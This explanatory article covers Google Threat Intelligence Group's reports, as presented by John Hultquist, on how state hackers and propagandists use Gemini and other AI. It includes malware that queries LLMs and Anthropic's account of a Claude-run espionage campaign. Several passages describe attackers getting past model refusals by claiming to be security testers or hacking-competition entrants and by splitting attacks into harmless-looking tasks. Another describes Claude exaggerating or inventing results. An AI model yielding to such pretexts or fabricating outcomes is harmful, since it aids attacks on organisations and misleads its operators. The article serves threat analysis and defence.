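# John Hultquist on state-backed hackers' use of Gemini and generative AI

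## Who John Hultquist is and what Google can see of hackers' AI use

John Hultquist is the chief analyst of Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers. Since January 2025, GTIG has published six reports on how government-backed hackers, criminals and propagandists use generative AI. Hultquist explains the reports to the press and to Google's customers. Most of the evidence concerns Gemini, Google's large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system trained on text to answer prompts and write prose or code. The reports are relevant to what security researchers call uplift, which is how much AI increases what an attacker can do or how fast they can do it. Google is unusually well placed to study uplift because it can read what some hackers type into Gemini. However, it can't see much of hackers' AI use, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because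 it sells products.

### From iSIGHT to Google

Hultquist took part in counterinsurgency operations with the US Army and later held senior intelligence analysis posts in the US government, according to the RSA Conference's *John Hultquist*, a 2017 speaker biography. He then joined iSIGHT Partners, a Texas threat intelligence company, which studied hacking groups and sold its findings to their likely victims. He created the firm's line of reporting on cyber espionage, according to MIT Technology Review's *John Hultquist*, a biography from his next job.

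FireEye, a maker of network security appliances, bought iSIGHT in January 2016, as Hackett reported in *FireEye Makes a Big Acquisition* (2016), and Hultquist went on to lead the team that tracked espionage for FireEye's government and commercial clients. FireEye already owned Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches. The two companies separated in late 2021, and Google then bought Mandiant for $5.4 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Completes $5.4 Billion Acquisition of Mandiant*. When the deal closed on 12 September 2022, Google (2022) announced that Mandiant would join Google Cloud and keep its brand. In 2023 Hultquist's title was still chief analyst at Mandiant Intelligence. Google Cloud's *John Hultquist* now lists him as chief analyst at GTIG. He also founded two security conferences, CYBERWARCON and SLEUTHCON, and teaches at Johns Hopkins University.

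### One intrusion, stage by stage

The best-known discovery from Hultquist's years at iSIGHT was Sandworm, a hacking group inside Russia's military intelligence service. Analysts call state-backed hacking groups APTs, short for "advanced persistent threats", and give many of them numbers. Sandworm is APT44.

Analysts call the stages of a hack the intrusion cycle. GTIG used seven stages in its January 2025 report, according to SC Media: researching the victim, preparing the tool, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing malware, controlling that malware from outside, and achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data.

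iSIGHT Partners' *iSIGHT discovers zero-day vulnerability CVE-2014-4114* (2014) describes an August 2014 campaign in which Sandworm targeted the Ukrainian government and at least one American organisation. The hackers favoured lures about the conflict in Ukraine, and they sent their emails around the time of a NATO summit on that subject, with a doctored PowerPoint file attached. When a recipient opened the file, a flaw in Windows let it fetch and run a second file from an outside source, and the attackers could then run any code they chose on the machine. In other attacks that year, the group used malware from the BlackEnergy family. The name Sandworm comes from coded references to the *Dune* novels in the web addresses of the group's control servers.

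Microsoft had no fix for the Windows flaw when the emails went out, which made it a zero-day. iSIGHT's researchers identified it on 3 September and worked with Microsoft for five weeks, until a patch was ready on 14 October. From then on the flaw was an n-day, meaning it was publicly known and had a fix, but attackers could still use it on machines without the patch.

iSIGHT knew very little about the last stage. It had not observed what data the hackers took, yet it wrote that the use of a zero-day "virtually guarantees" that every target fell victim to some degree. Hultquist told the reporter Robert Lemos that "NATO was hit", in a story redistributed by the mailing list Information Security News, but iSIGHT wrote in its post that NATO was "targeted", and with exploits other than the zero-day. He may well have known more than iSIGHT published. The difficulty of telling attempts from successes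 comes up repeatedly in GTIG's reports on AI.

An LLM could help at any point in this cycle. A hacker might ask it to profile the person who will receive the email, write the lure in good Ukrainian, or find out why the malware crashes. Agentic AI goes further by planning and carrying out a series of steps with software tools, with little or no human direction between them. GTIG also covers influence operations, which don't require a break-in. These are covert campaigns to sway opinion, for example with fake accounts, personas or articles.

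### Who writes the reports and who speaks for them

GTIG's six reports on the misuse of AI are:

- 29 January 2025: *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*
- 5 November 2025: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools*
- 12 February 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use*
- 11 May 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access*
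- 8 September 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI*
- 16 November 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*

A team writes these reports. The November 2026 report lists four writers, Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor, but not Hultquist. As chief analyst, he combines the findings of specialists who follow single groups into a judgement that a minister or a company's head of security can use. He did this under his own name in *Emboldened and Evolving* (Hultquist, 2024), a survey of the threat from state hackers, activists and criminals for NATO's summit that July. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2026), a Google newsletter for corporate security chiefs, he summarised the team's February report in five categories of misuse and wrote "we" throughout.

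Reporters want a named person who will give a short opinion, so they quote Hultquist on work that others did. Woollacott (2026), in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, quoted him on the September report under a headline that attributed its own quotation to "Google cyber researchers" in general. Journalists also add their own interpretations. In February 2026, GTIG wrote of "productivity gains" for attackers. The same day, The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* said hackers were using Gemini to "supercharge their attacks". A reader who took The Record's phrase for Google's finding or Hultquist's opinion would think AI helped attackers much more than GTIG had reported.

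### Three kinds of evidence

In its May 2026 report, GTIG said it drew on Gemini, Mandiant's breach investigations, and its own research, which includes studying malware and servers that hackers have used.

The Gemini evidence is the rarest, since few organisations can read a hacker's questions to an AI. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, GTIG analysts, with some help from an LLM, reviewed how state-backed groups and influence operations they already knew about had used the Gemini web app. A Google spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* that the work took place during 2024. Prompts show what a hacker wanted in the hacker's own words, often well before any attack.

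Prompt logs do not record what happened after Gemini answered. GTIG comes closest to showing this with a case in its February 2026 report, which The Record highlighted. A Chinese group used Gemini to compile information on specific people in Pakistan, and Google later found that the group "included similar targets in Pakistan in their campaign". This links a prompt to an operation, which most prompt logs cannot do. It does not show whether Gemini's answers helped the group, whether a search engine would have worked as well, or whether the campaign got into anyone's computer. For influence operations, GTIG often has no such link. In May 2026 it wrote that propagandists had sought Gemini's help with articles and other material, but that GTIG had not found the results in circulation.

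The Gemini evidence also depends on matching an account to a known group. GTIG reported in the same month that hackers were buying anonymous access to AI models through middlemen and automatically registering accounts in bulk. More careful hackers are presumably less likely to appear in Google's findings. Outsiders cannot check the matching. When iTnews asked how the company monitors the use of Gemini, for *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, a spokesperson said that Google respects user privacy and listed measures such as suspicious-link removal and user confirmations. Those measures protect Gemini's ordinary users from attack but do not explain how Google decides that an account belongs to a foreign intelligence service.

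Mandiant's investigations have the opposite strengths. Its staff work inside the networks of organisations that have been breached, so they can establish that an attack succeeded and often how far it went. They can seldom establish whether AI was involved, since a well-written phishing email, for example, looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Attackers sometimes reveal their use of AI by being careless or leaving their tools behind. CyberInsider described a 2026 breach from GTIG's September report in which the intruder had combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions for AI agents. Mandiant's cases are also a skewed sample, because they come from victims who noticed the intrusion and called in help.

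GTIG's third view of hackers' AI use comes from malware and servers. Some malicious programs contact an LLM while running, so their code shows the AI use directly. PROMPTSPY, a program for taking over Android phones, contains a prompt for Gemini in plain text. In other cases GTIG has to infer AI use from the code's style. In May 2026 it said it had "high confidence" that a criminal group had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. Its evidence for AI use was the script's textbook layout, its many explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. A human programmer could also write tidy, over-explained code, but an invented severity score is harder to explain without AI. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than a log of prompts. Even clear code shows what its developer intended but rarely how many victims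 there were.

The biggest gap is that Google cannot see what hackers ask rival companies' models, and no company can see what hackers ask models they run on their own machines. GTIG describes its two latest reports as covering "Gemini and other non-Google tools", but for the non-Google tools it has to rely on breaches, recovered code and whatever else it can find publicly. This makes trends in Gemini misuse hard to interpret. If a group stops using Gemini, Google's safeguards may have worked, or the group may have moved to a model Google cannot monitor.

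### What Google sells

Google sells both Gemini and protection against the people who misuse it. The web pages of GTIG's reports carry a "Get a Demo" banner for its threat intelligence service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day as the sixth report, presents the warning about autonomous attacks alongside Google AI Threat Defense, a product that runs on Gemini. Hultquist's February newsletter likewise moves from the threats to Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's AI agents for finding and fixing software flaws.

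Google would like Gemini to look safe because it sells the model, and would like the threat to look serious because it also sells defences. The most convenient finding for Google would be that hackers everywhere are taking up AI but get little out of Gemini. That is a reason to examine any such finding closely, though it is not evidence that GTIG shades its results.

However, Google also publishes misuse of its own product in some detail. GTIG named the exact version of Gemini that PROMPTSPY contacts, and it has described other malware that requests code from Gemini. Customers and regulators could hold these disclosures against the company, so they deserve more trust than a boast would. Broad claims that attacks are getting faster or more autonomous don't deserve the same trust, because they don't hurt Google's reputation and they help to sell its defences.

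### Where Hultquist stood in 2023

In August 2023, Mandiant's *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023) reported that hackers used AI mainly for social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), while propagandists had gone further with fake images and video. Hultquist was somewhat sceptical at first. In IT Pro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations*, he said that criminals and states would certainly find value in the technology, but that many forecasts of how they would use it were "speculative and not grounded in observation". Seventeen months later, GTIG published its first observations from inside Gemini.

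## What four states did with Gemini: research, fake job applicants and propaganda

For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, GTIG linked Gemini use to known groups by searching Google's platforms for the servers and other technical traces those groups leave. Its analysts then studied the prompts to see what the hackers used AI for and whether any of it was a new kind of attack.

GTIG found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, but described only four countries' use in detail. SC Media put the total at more than 40 state-backed groups. GTIG counted influence operations separately.

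| Country | Hacking groups | Influence groups | What the hackers mainly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | 8 | Phishing material, publicly known software flaws, foreign weapons and defences |
| China | More than 20 | 3 | Research on targets, help with moving deeper into networks |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed | Research on companies, malware code, job applications |
| Russia | 3 | 4 | Rewriting and encrypting existing malware |

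GTIG also gave some groups' shares of the activity, but never the number of prompts or accounts behind them. For example, it reported that Iran accounted for three quarters of propagandists' prompts, but the total could have been a few hundred or a million.

### What each country's hackers asked for

Iranian hackers used Gemini the most, even though GTIG counted fewer Iranian groups than Chinese ones. APT42, a group that concentrates on phishing, accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian use. It researched individual defence and policy experts, wrote material on cybersecurity themes, tailored some of it to an American defence organisation, and asked for translations in fluent English. GTIG also wrote that most of APT42's efforts went into publicly known software flaws. That is hard to reconcile with a focus on phishing, unless GTIG meant most of the group's technical research.

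Other Iranian requests had little to do with hacking. Groups asked about anti-drone systems, Israel's missile defences and jamming F-35 fighter jets. These questions count towards Iran's total, so Iran, the heaviest user of Gemini, did not necessarily get the most help with hacking.

GTIG said Chinese groups behaved more like an IT administrator working through routine tasks. Many of their questions were about how to reach more of a network after breaking in. One group asked how to install an Outlook add-in on every computer without the users noticing, and how to find the machines that administrators used. Chinese hackers also researched the US military, American IT providers and public information about US intelligence staff, and they looked up the web domains of targets in eight countries, mostly government agencies. Honest administrators ask many of the same technical questions, so often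 only the identity of the person asking made a prompt suspicious, and an AI model usually doesn't have that information.

North Korean groups used Gemini to research companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries. Some were organisations that the same group had already tried to attack in campaigns Google had disrupted. The groups also asked about South Korean nuclear plants, and Gemini gave facts that anyone could have found with a search engine. One group asked for code to record from a victim's webcam. Gemini wrote several versions, and the group kept asking, which GTIG took as a possible sign of frustration. This is one of the few places where GTIG's report has evidence of how useful Gemini's answers were, and these answers don't seem to have helped much.

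GTIG saw only three Russian hacking groups using Gemini, and most of what they did looked harmless. One asked for help translating publicly available malware into another programming language, adding encryption to code, and understanding how some malicious code worked. GTIG could not explain why Russian use was so low, but suggested that the hackers might be avoiding a Western platform where someone could watch them, running models on their own machines, using Russian products, or preferring another Western chatbot. In any of these cases, Russia could rank near the bottom of Google's list even if its hackers used a lot of AI.

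### More work, but no new kinds of attack

GTIG concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Hackers were doing more ordinary work, and doing it faster, but GTIG saw no sign of them developing novel capabilities. It compared generative AI's role for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that both security testers and criminals use. AI also helped less skilled hackers learn, build tools and copy existing techniques sooner. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, repeated the main finding in a GTIG post later that year, writing that hackers had until January used Gemini "mostly for productivity gains".

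The distinction between productivity and capability is useful, but it depends on whose capability one means. A novice who builds working malware for the first time can do something new, even if defenders have seen that kind of malware for years. GTIG looked for techniques that would be new to defenders and found none. Its evidence is fairly good, because it had the prompts and could see that most were requests for help with familiar tasks. Gemini also refused many of the more openly malicious requests. Hackers' attempts to get round its safeguards were basic and failed, according to GTIG.

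The evidence for the productivity gains is weaker. Fortune (2025) reported that hackers were using Gemini "to hack faster and more efficiently", which is close to GTIG's own wording. However, GTIG did not measure how long any task took with and without AI. It inferred the gain from the kinds of help hackers asked for and from their use of the tool. That inference is sensible, since few people keep using a tool that wastes their time, but it doesn't show how large the gain was.

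SC Media noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT a year earlier, when they described state hackers' use of it as limited and experimental. This supports Google's conclusion a little, but less than an independent study would, because all three companies were describing misuse of a product they wanted to look safe.

### The same countries a year later

By November 2025, GTIG was reporting that hackers had gone beyond using AI to be more productive and were deploying malware that called AI models as it ran. Everyday use of Gemini changed more gradually. GTIG's February 2026 report, covering the last quarter of 2025, describes LLMs as "essential tools" for state hackers' technical research, choice of targets and phishing, but it found no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

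GTIG had mainly described APT42 using AI to research people and polish text. A year later, the group had become more methodical. It used Gemini to search for official email addresses and research a target's possible business partners, looking for a believable reason to make contact. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get that person to engage.

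GTIG warned that hackers could also use models to keep up a long, believable conversation with a victim before sending any malicious file, which it called "rapport-building phishing". Clumsy grammar used to expose many foreign hackers, but they can now remove that clue with almost no effort by using an LLM. This probably helps Iranian and North Korean hackers writing in English more than hackers who already write it well.

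A North Korean group that GTIG calls UNC2970, which often poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to profile its targets. It looked up large cybersecurity and defence companies, specific technical jobs at them and the salaries for those jobs. The Chinese group that had researched people in Pakistan also gathered information about separatist organisations in several countries. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. CyberScoop described a group with that habit as North Korean, but GTIG attributed it to China. The mistake affects comparisons between countries because UNC795 was one of the heaviest users in the report.

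The closest link between prompts and an attack involved UNC6418, a group that GTIG could not tie to any country. It used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. In the Pakistan case, GTIG saw only similar targets. The UNC6418 link still doesn't show that anyone fell for the messages.

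When this report came out, Hultquist told The Record that the countries were difficult to compare because North Korea and Iran had adopted AI early to improve their social engineering, while Chinese hackers were developing a variety of agentic uses. His description of North Korea and Iran fits GTIG's evidence well. Iran's APT42 was already using Gemini for phishing in 2024, and GTIG had seen North Korea's APT43 visit several public chatbots and AI image generators.

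GTIG was more cautious than Hultquist about agentic AI. It wrote that hackers were "beginning to show interest" in building such tools, and its Chinese examples included UNC795's attempt to make an AI system for checking code. Hultquist may have been thinking beyond Gemini, since Google's rival Anthropic had by then reported a Chinese campaign that automated much of the attack. The countries' uses of AI also overlap more than his remark suggests, since APT42 was using Gemini to write and debug malware as well as to win over its targets.

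Hultquist also told CyberScoop that AI was "going to have an effect across the entire intrusion cycle". In its first report, GTIG had already described hackers using Gemini at every stage. Hultquist was predicting that this use would make a difference at every stage, a stronger claim than either report could establish.

### How a North Korean gets a job under a false name

North Korea earns money by placing its citizens in remote jobs at foreign companies that don't know who they are hiring. GTIG wrote in January 2025 that the scheme involved thousands of workers and had affected hundreds of US-based companies. The workers don't have to break into the company's systems, because the employer gives them an account and often a computer. GTIG, rather than Hultquist, described AI's role in the scheme.

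The worker needs a photo to match a false identity. GTIG noticed that one suspected worker's profile photo closely resembled several pictures on the internet, which suggested that someone had made it with an image manipulation tool. To find work, one North Korean group asked Gemini about jobs on LinkedIn, average salaries for particular roles and the best Discord servers for freelancers. It then had Gemini write cover letters based on job advertisements and draft proposals for freelance work. Workers also had accounts with Monica and Ahrefs, two services that help people write, which GTIG thought could make up for a lack of fluency.

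GTIG gives much more evidence of AI use in job applications than in interviews. The Gemini requests it described were about finding jobs and applying for them. A doctored photo and a fluent letter can win an interview, but on a video call the applicant has to match the photo and answer questions with little time to type. AI could help there too, by providing a false face or suggesting answers.

Once hired, the worker has to appear to be in the right country. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) lists proxies and laptop farms among the methods. A proxy passes internet traffic through another computer to hide its origin. In a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps employers' laptops running at a local address while the workers control them from abroad. AI does little for this part of the scheme, which needs a person to house and power the laptops.

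The employer pays the worker, who sends wages back to the North Korean government. Some of that money may have come from the AI industry, since GTIG found that workers had accounts with Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models.

AI probably makes the scheme cheaper to run, because a worker with an LLM can answer many more job advertisements, and in better English. But GTIG did not report how many applications succeeded, or whether those written with AI did better. By August 2026 the fraud had spread from IT into healthcare and sales. AI may have helped it spread, since sales jobs depend more on fluent language than programming does, but The Hacker News named only older methods.

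North Korean hackers pose as recruiters as well as job applicants. UNC2970 asked about salaries at defence companies to make false job offers convincing to people who already work there. Job applicants ask much the same questions, so an analyst who didn't know who was asking could easily mistake one scheme for the other, or either for an ordinary job search. iTnews reported in November 2025 that a North Korean group had used Gemini to write work excuses and meeting requests in Spanish, which would suit a fake colleague as well as a fake recruiter.

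The fake recruiters were still active a year later. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reported that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, highlighted the photos on a suspected North Korean group's recruiter profiles.

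### Propaganda: from drafting articles to running accounts

In GTIG's first report, Iran accounted for most of the use of Gemini for influence operations. Its eight groups mostly asked for basic editing and marketing work. They wanted translations that sounded human and English that sounded like a native speaker's. They asked Gemini to rewrite text on immigration and crime in a particular style, suggest catchy titles and hashtags, and make articles easier to find through search engines. One request was for a report critical of Bahrain.

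Chinese propagandists mainly used Gemini for research. The pro-China group DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for about three quarters of their activity and asked Gemini for articles in only a few cases. Half of the Russian activity came from a group linked to a consulting firm that works for the Russian government, and about 40% came from people connected with organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin used to control. The Russians asked how to build chatbots and connect software to LLMs. GTIG suspected that they wanted to run AI systems on their own machines, which would also keep Google from seeing their work.

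In February 2026, GTIG still described much the same uses. It added Saudi Arabia to the countries whose propagandists were using AI, and it mentioned political satire and printed posters as well as online material. It saw no evidence that anyone had successfully automated a campaign. In May, GTIG cited the pro-Russia campaign Operation Overload as an example of using synthetic media to make it look as if many people agreed.

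The November 2026 findings show some propagandists using AI to build systems that would spread their content and make their accounts look real. In 2024 they had mostly asked Gemini for text. Riley described a commercial contractor that was using Gemini to help build a platform that would run more than 100,000 social media accounts through cloud-based phone farms. People behind a separate platform, which targeted political opinion in Europe and the Middle East, asked an AI model to add camera flaws to its pictures so that they would pass for smartphone photos.

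The 100,000 figure is the number of accounts the contractor designed the platform to handle, not the number in use. The contractor was still building the system when GTIG found it, and social media companies would try to find and close the accounts. Still, that scale suggests the contractor thought accounts were scarcer than text, which makes sense now that text costs almost nothing to produce.

Even a full set of working accounts could produce content that nobody reads. GTIG's best evidence about audiences comes from DRAGONBRIDGE, which began using AI-generated news presenters in its YouTube videos in 2022. The videos did not bring significantly more engagement from real viewers, and Google closed the channels when it discovered them. This was one clumsy campaign on a platform that Google controls, so a better one might still do well elsewhere. Engagement is also only a rough measure of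 persuasion, since people share things they already believe and comment on things they think are absurd.

OpenAI has found campaigns that travelled further. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reported that the company rated the two at 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. They were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported that it considered high-impact. The operators were trying to place propaganda in real media outlets, where it would reach people who would never follow an anonymous account. Readers are much more likely to believe an article in a real outlet than a post from one of 100,000 fake accounts, but the article may still not change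 their minds. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

Hultquist's February remark about the intrusion cycle concerns hacking, so it does not answer that question. In 2023 he complained that many forecasts about AI were not based on observations. That is still largely true of forecasts about persuasion, although there is now plenty of output to observe.

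Four years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, James Sadowski and Alden Wahlstrom of GTIG wrote that pro-Russia campaigns were gradually returning to their prewar political aims, and that countries outside Ukraine should probably expect more of their attention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a later example from the American midterms of November 2026. A Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its claims.

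A voter who doubted the video and checked it with a chatbot could therefore have ended up believing it. The propagandists did not need an account with either company for this, so a search of Gemini prompts for known groups, like the one GTIG did for its first report, could have missed it. Nobody has shown how many Texans saw the video or the chatbots' answers, or whether any voted differently as a result.

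## AI-enabled malware, the Claude espionage campaign and who gains most

In its first report, GTIG had found hackers using Gemini mainly to do familiar work faster. On 5 November 2025, GTIG announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". Its main evidence was malware that calls an LLM while running on a victim's computer. Hackers had already used AI to help write malware, but the finished programs ran without a model.

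### How malware uses an LLM

Most malware contains its own instructions, so antivirus software can check files for signatures, which are distinctive pieces of code from known malware. Malware that calls an LLM can instead contain a written request, which it sends to the model over the internet before running the code that comes back. The harmful commands are not in the file when the antivirus software scans it, and the model may generate them differently each time.

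This helps less against security software that monitors behaviour, since a program that copies every document on a computer looks suspicious whoever wrote its commands. The request to the model is also a new clue for defenders to search for.

GTIG listed five programs with what it considered novel AI features:

| Malware | Use of AI | Status, according to GTIG |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Has Gemini rewrite its code | Experimental |
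| PROMPTLOCK | Gets ransomware scripts from an LLM | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Gets commands for copying documents from an LLM | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other secrets | Used in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI security tools | Used in operations |

The list makes the trend look bigger than it was. Researchers at New York University created PROMPTLOCK, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for a real threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. FRUITSHELL targets AI defences and, as GTIG describes it, does not get its commands from a model. Hackers had used only two on the list, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, with an LLM in real operations.

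GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. The program hides behind a fake installer, and a component called "Thinking Robot" asks Gemini for code to help it avoid antivirus software. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour, but the author had switched off its self-update function and limited how often it could contact Gemini. GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. GTIG did not know who had written the program, though the file names suggested a criminal hoping to trick as many people as possible.

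APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, was already using PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, where the government's cyber emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. The program is disguised as an image generator. While the user types image descriptions, it contacts Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available Chinese model, through the AI platform Hugging Face. It requests Windows commands to gather details of the computer and its network, and to copy office documents, PDFs and text files into one folder. It runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the hackers. GTIG had never before seen malware query an LLM in a live operation.

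APT28's programmers could easily have written these commands themselves. Using a model kept the commands out of the file, but it made PROMPTSTEAL depend on an outside service and on the model making no mistakes. GTIG did not report how many computers the program reached or what it stole. Later samples were better disguised, so APT28 evidently thought the method was worth developing.

### A step forward, but a small one

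Hultquist told O’Flaherty (2025), for *AI Autopsy*, that most of this malware was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". He added: "It won't be long before this is simply practical."

Outside researchers were less impressed by the discoveries. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty they were "pretty minor". He cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had noted that PROMPTFLUX has no way of evading antivirus software and sends the problem to Gemini, which can't solve it either. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro said malware that relied on an outside service was more likely to fail, and that Google had already disabled the keys these programs used. He also thought a connection to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody used it.

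These objections apply more to PROMPTFLUX than to the malware hackers were actually using. Sancho said all the samples called Gemini, but PROMPTSTEAL calls Qwen, so Google cannot cut it off. Hugging Face could cancel the access tokens, which APT28 had probably stolen, but the group could steal more or run the model on its own server. QUIETVAULT avoids the problem by using AI tools the victim has already installed.

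The samples were not always easy to detect. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O'Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. He meant this as reassurance, but it also means that up to two thirds of the scanners missed PROMPTLOCK and up to half missed QUIETVAULT.

GTIG called the malware "still nascent" and wrote that "we are only now starting to see this type of activity". The same report repeatedly described state hackers' use of Gemini as similar to what GTIG had found in January. The evidence for a "new operational phase" therefore came mostly from two programs, and Hultquist's "step forward from hypothetical" describes it better.

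In February 2026, GTIG also reported HONESTCUE, malware that gets code from Gemini to download and launch a second piece of malware. It can do this without saving the second piece to disk. GTIG thought one person or a small group with limited skills was probably still testing the idea.

### The Claude campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which its model Claude did most of the hacking. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly described all 30 organisations as breached.

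The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to widely available security-testing tools. A person entered a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person then decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected login details, tested where they worked and searched databases for valuable information. People approved its moves deeper into the network and made the final decision about what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

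Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got round this by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. GTIG had described a similar trick a week earlier. When Gemini refused to help a Chinese hacker find flaws in a compromised system, the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave useful advice. According to GTIG's first report, hackers' attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards had failed.

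Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. Requests peaked at several a second, too many for a person to have typed. The estimate covers running the attacks but not preparing for them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the system was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. Anthropic was inconsistent about what the figure measured. Its website described it as a share of the whole campaign, as PC Gamer noted in *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

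Klein's other estimate, that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, is easier to interpret. The operators still had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated some findings and made others up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

### What the critics wanted to see

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check their own networks. He added that the hackers had used only standard techniques that defenders could already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately with organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but said that outsiders still didn't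 know which tasks AI had sped up, or how often people had to step in.

Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. He asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic's 90% figure was the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it succeeded. The attackers broke into a handful of about 30 targets, so most of the attacks probably failed.

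Beaumont was right that the techniques were familiar, as Anthropic also said, but a group that can run ordinary attacks with a tenth of the staff has still gained something. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence came close to conceding this. He told reporters that AI sped things up for a "tiny fraction" of attackers and probably lowered labour costs, but did not meaningfully change the threat.

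The lack of public evidence is a more serious problem. Only Anthropic can read the prompts sent to Claude, just as only Google can read those sent to Gemini. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders and urged them to use more of it. It did not publish the failed attempts, which would show how much time Claude had saved. Its attribution of the campaign to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and hackers who worked office hours and took weekends off, but he withheld some of the evidence. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

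Some researchers in the same article doubted that agents could carry out multi-step attacks without human input, or automate attacks much better than older tools, but that view is now out of date. By October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on how to defend against highly automated intrusions.

### Hultquist's assessment in February 2026

Hultquist discussed automated attacks by states with CyberScoop three months after Anthropic's announcement, when GTIG published its February 2026 report. In *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*, he said many countries were still experimenting to find out where AI helped more than it got in the way. "Nobody's got everything completely worked out," he said. He also predicted in the interview that AI would affect the entire intrusion cycle.

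In his newsletter article on 18 February, Hultquist wrote that hackers were adopting AI slowly, but in ways that would "clearly represent a serious challenge" to companies' defenders. He counted experiments with agentic AI among "the most concerning developments", giving the example of APT31, a Chinese group that was using it to automate reconnaissance and expand its operations. He also warned about distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper copy. GTIG had caught one attempt involving more than 100,000 prompts, but the distillation it had seen came from companies and researchers, not state hackers.

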